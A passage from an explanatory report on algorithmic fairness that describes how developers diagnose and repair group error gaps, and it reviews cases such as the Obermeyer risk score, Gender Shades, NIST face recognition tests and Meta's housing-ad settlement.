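If the developer trained 100 versions of the system on different random samples of the same size, and took the majority answer for each case, the system's error could be split into three parts. *Variance* is the error from single versions departing from the majority answer. It is large when data is scarce, because each version then depends on which few people happened to be in its sample. *Poor fit* is the error from the majority answer differing from the best answer anyone could give with the same inputs. (Statisticians call this "bias", which has nothing to do with discrimination.) *Noise* is the error that even the best possible answer would make, because the inputs lack some information or the labels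 are wrong. For yes-or-no errors, the split needs a small correction, because a single version is sometimes right by chance when the majority is wrong.

A *learning curve* separates variance from the other two. The developer trains the system on growing amounts of data and measures each group's error rate on people outside the training data. The results usually follow a curve of the form

error rate = floor + *a* / *n*ᵇ

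where *n* is the number of training examples and *a* and *b* are constants. The second term is the variance, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The floor consists of poor fit and noise, and more data of the same kind doesn't lower it.

Suppose group B's error rate is 14% with 500 training examples from that group, 10% with 2,000 and 8% with 8,000. The second fourfold increase lowered the error rate half as much as the first. If this continues, the next two increases will lower it by 1 point and then half a point, and it will eventually level off at a floor of 6%. Group A has 8,000 examples, an error rate of 5% and a floor of 3%. If the developer has only 500 examples from group B, the gap between the groups is 9 points. Six of these come from the shortage of data, because B is 8 points above its floor and A is only 2 points above its own. The other 3 points are the difference between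 the floors.

To find out what causes those 3 points, the developer can try a more flexible model. If B's floor falls to 4% while A's stays at 3%, poor fit caused at least 2 of the 3 points. Chen and colleagues point out that noise cancels out when two models are tested on the same cases, so this comparison works even though noise is hard to measure. The remaining point may come from noise, in which case the developer needs better inputs or labels. This method depends on estimating the floors, which is often difficult with the amount of data developers have.

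Chen and colleagues applied the method to a model that uses American census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Its false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. The researchers estimated from the learning curves that unlimited data would reduce the gap in false negatives from 6 percentage points to about 4, but leave the gap in false positives at about 8.

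They also looked for the groups with the largest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. One possible reason is that the census variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help more than data on more people.

### Collecting more examples

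If the cause is too little data, the developer has to decide how much to collect and from whom. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extended the learning curve so that a group's error rate depends both on its own examples and on the total:

error rate = floor + *a* / (own examples)ᵖ + *c* / (all examples)^*q*

Fitting this curve to five datasets showed that data from one group doesn't always improve a model's results for another. When a model sorted pictures of animals and vehicles, its results for each group depended almost entirely on that group's own examples. When a model looked for cancer in photographs of skin, pictures of older patients improved its results for younger patients, but not the other way around.

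The exponent *p* determines how much more data the repair needs. It was about 0.5 for the animals and vehicles, so halving the part of the error that data can remove takes four times as many examples. For skin photographs of patients aged 55 and over, it was about 0.2, so it takes 32 times as many. These estimates are uncertain, but doubling the data is unlikely to halve the errors.

A developer who cares only about overall accuracy should still collect extra data from small groups. If all groups are equally hard to learn, the best share of the training data for each group is proportional to its share of users raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). With *p* = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of users should supply

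0.1^0.67 / (0.1^0.67 + 0.9^0.67) ≈ 19%

of the training data. The reason is that the first few hundred examples from a group prevent many more errors than the same number added to a group that already has thousands.

Rolf and colleagues also checked whether a developer can use a small pilot sample to decide what data to collect. They drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the curves and calculated the mix that should minimize the error for the genre with the higher error. On average, this mix did better than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to the population. But when they repeated the exercise with ten different pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%. Collecting data in stages and measuring again after each one is therefore safer.

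### Starting with the worst-served group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, turn this into an algorithm. A version for a developer who can recruit new people looks like this:

1. Train a first version of the system.
2. Measure each group's error rate on a *validation set*, which consists of people outside the training data.
3. Find the group with the highest error rate.
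4. Collect new examples from that group, add them to the training data and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the highest error rate stops falling or the money runs out.
6. Give the final version to the tester, who checks it on a confirmation sample that played no part in the loop.

Here are two rounds for groups A and B from the earlier example and a third group, C:

| | Training examples (A, B, C) | Errors, A | Errors, B | Errors, C |
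|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000, 500, 500 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| After round 1 | 8,000, 2,000, 500 | 5.1% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| After round 2 | 8,000, 2,000, 2,000 | 5.2% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

Group B has the highest error rate at the start, so the developer collects 1,500 examples from it. Group C then has the highest rate, so the next 1,500 come from group C. After these two rounds, the highest error rate of any group has fallen from 14% to 10%, while group A's has risen slightly. A third round would return to group B, but another 1,500 examples would lower its error rate only to about 9%, because its floor is 6%.

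With 200 people per group in the validation set, the developer would mistake B for the worst group in round 2 about a third of the time. This does little harm because the two rates are so close. Repeatedly making decisions based on the validation set is a more serious problem because it makes the set's scores too optimistic, so the developer has to keep the confirmation sample out of those decisions.

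Abernethy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted whether patients would return to the hospital, using 101,766 hospital records split equally among training, validation and a final test. On the test records, which the loop had never used, the method lowered the error for the two oldest age groups. On two much smaller datasets, the researchers used the same records for training, choosing the worst group and reporting the results, so those experiments can't show how the method would work on new people. In those experiments, the other groups' errors typically rose as the worst group's fell. The researchers prove that the method approaches the lowest possible loss for the worst group, but their proof covers only simple models such as logistic regression, not neural networks.

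The loop works badly if noise causes the worst group's errors. If group B's cameras were so poor that its error rate could not fall below 12%, the loop would spend the whole budget on B and never reach C. The researchers suggest sometimes drawing an example from the whole population instead. Fitting a learning curve after each round would also show when to stop. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) describes a related way to give harder groups more of a fixed budget, though Abernethy and colleagues object that it relies on assumptions that often fail in practice.

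### Reweighting the existing data

A developer who can't collect new data can give more weight to existing examples from underrepresented groups. If a group makes up 10% of users but only 1% of the training data, each of its examples gets ten times the usual weight. This doesn't add any new people to the data, so if the group's examples come from only 50 people, the model may learn their peculiarities. The developer can also train the model to minimize the error for the group with the highest error, instead of the average error.

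In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, training for the worst-performing group worked better than reweighting on both image tasks. Reweighting had little effect on predictions of income or online course completion, and it worsened predictions of book ratings. Both methods helped most when a group was almost absent from the training data. Starting with a well-balanced training set helped more than either method.

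### A risk score that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems used a risk score to choose patients with complex health problems for extra care, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. Reweighting would not have fixed the score, because it predicted the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its use at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

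The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

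Race wasn't one of the score's inputs. The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the next year, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care, so the software scored them as healthier than they were. A developer who ran the loop above on this model would have measured errors in predicted costs and found almost nothing to repair.

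To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training target | Black patients | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
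| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's training target to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. The new model found fewer of the most expensive patients but more of the sickest.

Doctors' judgment did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

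The researchers took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they finished their analysis. When they shared the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

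This study analyzed records and did not randomly assign hospitals or patients to the old or new score. The 84% therefore describes one measure of bias in a dataset, not a reduction in illness or missed care. The new target may also have a milder form of the same problem. People who visit doctors less get fewer diagnoses, so a count of recorded conditions can still make them look healthier than they are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case to examine a different decision, what information to give a model whose target is biased.

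### What happened to the repaired score

Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped to include the improvements in a future version, but it is unclear whether hospitals received it. That October, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group either to show that its product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its score to find sick people.

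Obermeyer (2024) stated in his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied remained in use, but he didn't say which ones. Senator Wyden (2024), who chaired the committee, identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, in a statement for the hearing. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own risk models, which use diagnoses, and reported no sign of racial bias. A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence, like any audit a company controls.

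A different change of target has been tested with real patients. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In September 2024, some clinics switched from ranking patients by their risk of an emergency or hospital visit to ranking them by how much the care management program was likely to reduce that risk. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer such visits per 1,000 patients per month than those that kept the old ranking (95% interval 72 to 113).

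The result is promising but needs confirmation. The clinics and Waymark, the company that runs the program, decided together who would switch, and several of the researchers work for Waymark. The change may also not explain the whole effect. Only 31% of patients took part, and the estimated effect among them was 208 visits, which would account for about 64 of the 92. Chance or some other difference between the clinics could explain the rest. The benefits were similar across ethnic groups, so the change seems to have helped everyone without necessarily narrowing any gap.

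### Changing the threshold

Changing a threshold takes much less work than retraining a model. Suppose a selfie check wrongly rejects 10% of genuine users in group A and 20% in group B. A lower threshold for group B could cut its rejection rate to 10%, but might raise the share of impostors who get into group B's accounts from 0.1% to 0.4%. The system would also have to know each user's group, and treating people differently because of their ethnicity may be illegal. A single lower threshold for everyone avoids those two problems but lets in more impostors overall.

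A threshold is also easy to change back. British police raised one to reduce bias in face searches, then reversed the change. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should consider such corrections only when they have reason to believe the model already fits each group as well as possible. A new threshold adds no information, so it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing another.

### Editing a trained model

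Developers can also change a neural network directly. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a method that looks for the parts of a network responsible for unequal results and adjusts only those. This method produced the most reliable improvements in the paper's own comparison. Two other methods, Arachne and FairArachne, left some fairness measures worse than in the original model on data about reoffending and medical spending.

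Developers often correct a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A developer could use pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and train the model to give both the same answer. The tester should then check the repair with names that weren't in those pairs.

Karvonen and Marks, whose audit found large gaps in interview rates with realistic hiring instructions, tried editing the models' internal activity. They used simple artificial examples to find the patterns that correspond to race and sex, then neutralized those patterns while the models read real résumés. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tested, including those with company details, and usually below 1 point. Outsiders can make this repair only on models whose weights they can download. It also wouldn't help with a rule that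 rejects everyone who has had a career break, and in medicine it could remove information needed for a diagnosis, such as the patient's sex.

### Repairs under new conditions

A repair may fail in a new place if it depends on a pattern found only in the original data. Suppose a hospital takes most X-rays of group B with a portable machine, and a model makes more mistakes on those X-rays. Adding more of them to the training data may help at that hospital but not at one that uses the same machine for everybody. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains that common repair methods make incompatible assumptions, since some assume that future cases will resemble the training data and others assume that the training data contains a misleading pattern that future cases will lack. The paper recommends drawing a diagram of causes first and then deciding which of them the model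 may use.

Some evidence suggests that a repair for one bias can also work on another with the same cause. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) reports that accuracy for the worst group differed by less than 3% between problems that its theory classifies as equivalent. A developer still has to know enough about both problems to tell whether they are equivalent.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method that uses learning curves to choose between collecting more data and changing what the model is trained to predict. AEquity estimates from a small sample how hard each group's data is to learn. With records from 1,024 patients, it found a clear difference between high-risk Black and White patients when the target was cost, and no significant difference when the target was chronic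 conditions. It would therefore have pointed to the repair Obermeyer's team found. On chest X-rays, collecting data as AEquity recommended reduced gaps between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The researchers had set the test patients aside beforehand, which makes overfitting unlikely. But those patients came from the same collection as the training data, so the result may not hold at other hospitals.

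Wrong labels are harder to deal with. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested repairs on models that trace outlines in pictures, after training them on outlines that were too small. On photographs of faces with the most severe label errors, most repairs left a gap of about 12 points in how well the traced outlines matched the true ones, roughly the same as with no repair. Only one method, SCD, consistently reduced that gap. On microscope images of cells, other methods did best, and the top method depended on the measure. The study also found that audits show bias much more clearly when they use correct labels, which testers often don't have.

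### Closing a gap without helping anyone

A developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the better-served group. In the selfie example, the software could randomly reject one in nine of the genuine users it now accepts from group A. Both groups would then have an error rate of 20%, and nobody would be better off. Philosophers and lawyers call this *leveling down*. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) examines it in image classifiers, using the same split into noise, poor fit and variance.

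A training method that rewards equal error rates can have an effect similar to rejecting people at random, though developers rarely do that on purpose. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can remove the gap in error rates without new information or extra errors. They consider random corrections unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Testers can guard against leveling down (closing the gap by making results worse for the better-served group) by publishing each group's error rate before and after the repair and counting the repair as a success only if the worse-served group improves.

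A loss for one group isn't always leveling down. A care program with 1,000 places can't admit more Black patients without admitting fewer others. If the new patients are sicker than those they replace, the program does more good with the same money.

A repair can also fail some members of the group it is meant to help. Suppose 80% of group B are under 50, with an error rate of 12%, and the rest are older, with an error rate of 22%. The group's overall rate is 14%. The developer collects new examples online, mostly from younger people. The error rate for younger people falls to 6%, while the rate for older people rises to 24%. Group B's overall rate is now 9.6%, so the repair looks successful even though the people with the most errors are worse off. Testers can catch this only if they compare error rates by age within the group, or search for clusters of errors as Chen and colleagues did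 with occupations.

Some gains also disappear on new data because they were due to chance. The update that Essex Police's supplier made after the Cambridge study therefore still needs an independent test.

### Turning test subjects into training data

Data from the people a system fails is often the most useful for fixing it. In the example above, all 3,000 new training examples came from groups B and C. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from specific groups can subject them to extra surveillance or bypass their consent. Some members of these groups may also not want the system to work better on them, for instance if the police use it to search crowds.

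People who agree to take part in a test haven't necessarily agreed to let a developer train a product on their photographs. A tester can keep a participant's photograph and delete it on request. Once a developer has trained a model on the photograph, deleting the file doesn't undo its effect on the model, and the developer may have to retrain the model without it. Removing names doesn't make the photographs anonymous, because the face itself identifies the person.

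Testers should therefore ask for consent to testing and consent to training separately. They can first draw the confirmation sample at random from everyone who agreed to be tested, then ask only the remaining people whether the developer may train on their pictures. If the confirmation sample instead included only people who refuse training, it wouldn't resemble the users.

A tester can also keep all the pictures and give the developer only a description of the failures, such as "women over 60 in dim light". The developer then has to recruit and pay its own participants, which costs more but keeps the test set secret. A tester working with medical records may have to withhold them. Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't publish their patients' data, so they released artificial records. These protect patients, but a developer who relies on them can fix only the failures that the artificial records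 reproduce.

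## Do error gaps shrink after results are published?

Publishing a bad result might push a developer to fix its system. The best-known evidence that this works comes from a 2017 test of three face analysis products and a second test a year later.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, which is a different task from identifying the person. They first found that 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a failure on darker faces would barely have affected the overall score.

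"Gender Shades" used a new test set made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliaments publish these portraits with names and allow others to use them. The researchers chose countries with many women in parliament, three in Africa and three in northern Europe to get a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". Each of the four combinations of sex and skin tone had at least 270 people.

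The products were Microsoft's and IBM's face analysis services and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows each one's error rate.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

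Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so comparing results only by skin tone would not have shown that its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which could have caused some of the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and about a fifth of the members had lighter skin. The error rates for darker women there were 24% to 36%, and no product made a mistake on a lighter woman. There were only about 27 lighter women, so by the 3/*n* rule their true error rate could have been as high as 11%, still far below 24%. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. The comparison doesn't show that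 skin tone itself was the cause, and the researchers suggest that face shape or how women present themselves might also have mattered.

The test used official portraits of politicians, who are not a random or representative sample of the products' users. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

### The follow-up

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first test. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested those versions on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first study had not named.

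| Product | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named products' error rates for a group of 270 women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 6 to 8 points, so the gap didn't shrink because the products got worse for everyone else. The margin of error for a group of 270 is at most 6 points, so the drop in the women's error rates is too large to be due to chance.

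### What five companies can prove

The named products clearly improved on this test, but it is much less clear that they improved because they were named. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier result for Amazon or Kairos, so their follow-up cannot show whether those products also improved. Amazon's error rate could have been 55% in 2017, in which case it fell by more than Microsoft's and IBM's did without any publicity, or it could already have been 31%, in which case it did not improve at all.

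The 2018 results alone are not enough to establish whether naming the companies had an effect. The three named products had the three lowest error rates, the most favorable result possible. But there are ten ways to pick three products out of five, so this would happen 10% of the time if naming had no effect and the named companies had been chosen at random. This means no ranking of the five products could have been statistically significant at the 5% level. IBM and Kairos were also only 5.5 points apart, and if they had traded places, the probability would have been 20%.

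Buolamwini and Gebru didn't randomly select the companies they named, either. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI and had large market shares. Such companies might improve faster than a small firm like Kairos whether or not anyone criticizes them, although this doesn't explain Amazon's results.

Using the same portraits twice is another weakness. The researchers offered the test set for download, and the parliaments had already put the pictures online, so a company could have trained on them or picked the version that scored best on them. There is no evidence that any company did. Microsoft wrote that it had changed its training data and its testing, which sounds like a real repair. A second set of portraits, from parliaments the first study hadn't used, would have shown whether the improvement was general or limited to these 1,270 people.

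The timing is some evidence that publicity helped. The error rate for darker women, the group the study had singled out, fell from 34.5% to 4.1% within about a year, which would be a large coincidence if publicity had no effect. But lighter men already had error rates below 1%, so any general improvement would also have shown up mostly among darker women.

Researchers cannot follow these products for much longer because IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

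### The government's face recognition tests

The US standards agency NIST avoids the problem of reused pictures by keeping its test photographs secret. Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm for free, and NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. These tests cover face recognition, not guessing a person's sex, and some of the algorithms are prototypes.

For its 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The main result was that gaps in false positives were much larger than gaps in false negatives and occurred in many, but not all, of the algorithms. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false positive rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for White ones. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positive rates were higher for African American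 women, according to the summary that Price (2019) reproduces in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to the same summary.

*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, emphasized the exceptions. Some highly accurate algorithms had differences in false positives too small to detect in searches, and most algorithms missed Black men less often than White men. This doesn't contradict NIST's main result. A police force may avoid most of the problem by buying one of the best algorithms, but not by buying a typical one or keeping an old one.

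**False negatives** have become much rarer since then. Grother (2026), the scientist who runs the tests, describes "broad durable gains" in the presentation *Face Recognition*. In one example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. The remaining misses come mostly from very poor pictures, injuries, children and long gaps between photographs. When one 2024 algorithm searched a list of 1.6 million people, it missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose earlier picture was taken ten years before, in their early teens. At most other ages, the algorithms recognize men more easily than women.

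Gaps in **false positives**, however, remain large. Grother shows that one algorithm, comparing pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam, a 15-fold difference. In searches with another algorithm, the false positive rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. In the trade press, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) also reports that gaps persist in NIST's latest comparisons of photograph pairs.

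Part of the gap in searches comes from who is on the list. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes a list of about 350,000 people from four regions of birth who had crossed the US border. Its examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one 19 times as high for West African women. But the list held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. Since most false matches are with someone of the same sex and region, having more similar people on the list creates more chances for a mistake. Dividing each group's rate by its number of people on the list reduces the first gap to about 60-fold and raises the second to about 50-fold. After this adjustment, West African women fare about as badly as East Asian women,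 and they would have far more false positives on a list that contained more West Africans.

NIST also highlights a case in which the rate was at most three times that of Eastern European women, so neither faces nor the technology makes gaps of 50 or 60 times inevitable.

### Why higher accuracy leaves the gap in place

False negatives and false positives have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on the photograph, for instance on whether the camera underexposes dark skin or points at the right height for a tall person. Algorithms that tolerate bad pictures will therefore reduce false negatives for everyone. False positives occur even with excellent pictures, because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups. One possible reason is that its training data contained too few people from those groups.

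The way thresholds are set also affects which gaps shrink. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall rate of false matches, and operators often do something similar. A better algorithm then misses fewer matches but produces just as many false ones. Suppose an improvement cuts the share of missed matches from 4% to 0.4% in group A and from 2% to 0.2% in group B. Group A still has twice the rate, but the gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.2. The gap in false matches doesn't shrink this way unless the developer makes the scores of different groups more alike. An operator who cared more about false matches could raise the threshold and use the gain in accuracy to reduce those errors instead.

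It is hard to tell how much the gaps in false positives have changed since 2019, because the mugshot searches compared Americans by race, while the newer searches use different photographs and compare people by region of birth. NIST's table for comparisons of two photographs is better for measuring a trend. It lists the date of each submission and the ratio between the highest and lowest group false match rates, all measured the same way.

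NIST's tests are also weak evidence about whether publishing results shrinks error gaps, but for a different reason than the follow-up to *Gender Shades*. NIST names every developer, so there is no unnamed group for comparison. Gaps in false positives remain after seven years of published results, but nobody knows how large they would be if NIST had kept the results private.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

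Meta, the owner of Facebook, changed its advertising system under legal pressure. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. Two groups can be equally eligible for an apartment ad and still see it at very different rates. This difference is unequal treatment rather than a gap in error rates, because there is no right answer for who should see an ad.

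Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 by buying groups of ads that ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and differed only in content. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female. The team also found racial differences in who saw housing ads. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the team used public voter records to target Black people in some parts of North Carolina and White people in others, then inferred race from viewers' locations. They also swapped the regions and ran the ads again to cancel out regional differences.

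The researchers also made some ad pictures almost completely transparent. People saw a blank image, but software could still read it, and the ads still went to different audiences. Facebook's software must therefore have been choosing viewers by the picture's content, before any viewer could react to it.

The federal housing department had opened its own case in 2018 and charged the company shortly before this research came out. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* describes what followed. The department sued in June 2022 and settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about half a minute of its revenue that year. More importantly, it agreed to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads and to build a new *Variance Reduction System*. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system, which works roughly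 like this:

1. Meta shows a housing ad to a large enough group of people.
2. The system estimates the share of viewers of each sex and ethnicity. It infers ethnicity from surnames and addresses, and adds random noise to protect privacy.
3. It compares these shares with those of everyone in the target audience.
4. If they differ, it changes how the ad competes for later viewers, then measures again.

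The *variance* is the difference between an ad's target audience and the audience that sees it. If women make up 50% of the target audience and 65% of the views, the variance for sex is 15%. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced targets for the end of that year. The variance for sex had to be 10% or less in 91.7% of housing ads, and the variance for estimated ethnicity had to be 10% or less in 81.0%.

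### The outside reviewer

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked whether Meta met the targets. Meta proposed the firm and the Justice Department consented, an arrangement less independent than the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat but better than letting a company choose alone. Guidehouse calculated the variance for each housing ad itself, separately for sex and estimated ethnicity, instead of relying only on Meta's summary. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. In July 2023, Meta announced that Guidehouse had verified its compliance.

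Its calculation still relied on guesses about ethnicity. If there were only two groups and the method misclassified a fifth of each as the other, a true variance of 15% would appear as 9%, and the ad would pass. Guidehouse did use artificial data, though, to examine how the noise and the cutoffs for assigning ethnicity affected the results.

Later experiments by outsiders support the claim that the system works. In 2025 Basileal Imana and colleagues bought real ads and found that the system reduced variance but also raised the price of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They pointed out that the settlement counts views, not the number of different people who see an ad, and that it would let Meta close a gap by showing housing ads to fewer people in every group.

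The repair is also limited to what the law covers. Meta planned to extend the system from housing to job and credit ads, but the settlement doesn't cover education. Imana and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta showed for-profit college ads to a larger share of Black users than matching public university ads. Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on June 27, 2026.

### Which explanation fits?

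Legal pressure is the best explanation for Meta's change. The company built a system to meet a numerical target in a court agreement, and applied it first to the kind of ads covered by the lawsuit. Publicity alone had not produced such a system in the three years after the 2019 experiments. But a law has to set a target to have this effect. New York City's hiring law sets none, and most employers that researchers checked had posted no audit.

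No law required the companies to act on *Gender Shades*, so publicity is a plausible cause of at least some of the improvement. It probably helped that the study named the products, gave one striking figure for each, and described a failure that engineers could repair by collecting more pictures. False positives in face searches seem harder to repair and are harder to explain in a headline.

Customers may matter most for products that governments buy. A border agency can compare algorithms on NIST's site before signing a contract, and Britain's Home Office chose its new face search software partly based on tests. But if buyers look only at the overall ranking, developers have little commercial reason to narrow an error gap. Buyers also slow progress by keeping old software. Grother warns about "legacy algorithms" and urges agencies to write upgrades into their contracts, because an improvement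 on NIST's leaderboard doesn't help travelers at an airport that still uses a 2018 version.

Missed matches have fallen for years across many developers, most likely because of general technical progress. That progress would have narrowed the gap in missed matches between groups, measured in percentage points, even if nobody had published results by group. Any study of publicity's effect has to subtract this trend first, which the follow-up to *Gender Shades* could not do.

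### An experiment on publication

Testers could separate these causes by deciding at random whose results to publish first:

1. List the products on sale for one purpose, such as selfie checks, and test them all without announcing it.
2. Sort the products into sets of three with similar error gaps, and keep products from the same company together.
3. In each set, choose one product at random for immediate publication. Send the second company its results in private, and tell the third nothing.
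4. After a year, test all the products again on new people recruited in the same way.
5. Compare how much the gaps changed, then publish everything.

Products whose results are not reported to anyone show how much gaps shrink because of technical progress and any new laws. Comparing them with products whose results are reported privately to the company shows how much companies do simply because they learn of a problem. The difference between private and public reporting is the effect of publicity. To learn whether customers cause that effect, testers could also ask a random half of buyers to read the published results, then record which buyers switch products.

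Suppose gaps shrink by an average of 4 points a year without publication, publication adds another 4, and changes vary across products with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting the effect of publication with 80% power then takes about 2 × 7.84 × 5² / 4² ≈ 25 products in each of three arms, or 75 in total. If publication adds only 2 points, it takes nearly 300 in total. NIST receives enough algorithms for a 75-product trial, but there were probably too few gender classifiers on the market in 2018 to run one.

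Companies in the silent arm would read about their competitors' failures and might check their own products, which would make publication look less effective than it is. Testers could estimate this effect by running the experiment in several separate markets and publishing early in only some. Withholding results for a year is also hard to justify if people are being hurt, so the testers should set a limit in advance and immediately disclose any failure that exceeds it. They would have to leave those products out of the comparison, so they would learn little about how publication affects the worst systems.

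A tester with only a few products could randomize within each one. For example, the tester might measure the error gaps for older users and for users with dark skin, publish one at random, and check a year later whether the published gap had shrunk more than the other. Each company then serves as its own comparison, so differences in size or skill between companies matter much less. The method would underestimate the effect of publication if a repair for one group also helped the other.

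## Do the tests reduce harm to people?

A smaller error gap helps people only if fewer of them end up wrongly arrested, turned down for a job or denied care. Several things have to happen between a test result and that outcome:

1. The operator learns of the result.
2. The operator changes the system or its settings.
3. Staff make better decisions with the improved output, and don't become less careful because they trust it more.
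4. Fewer people suffer a wrong decision.

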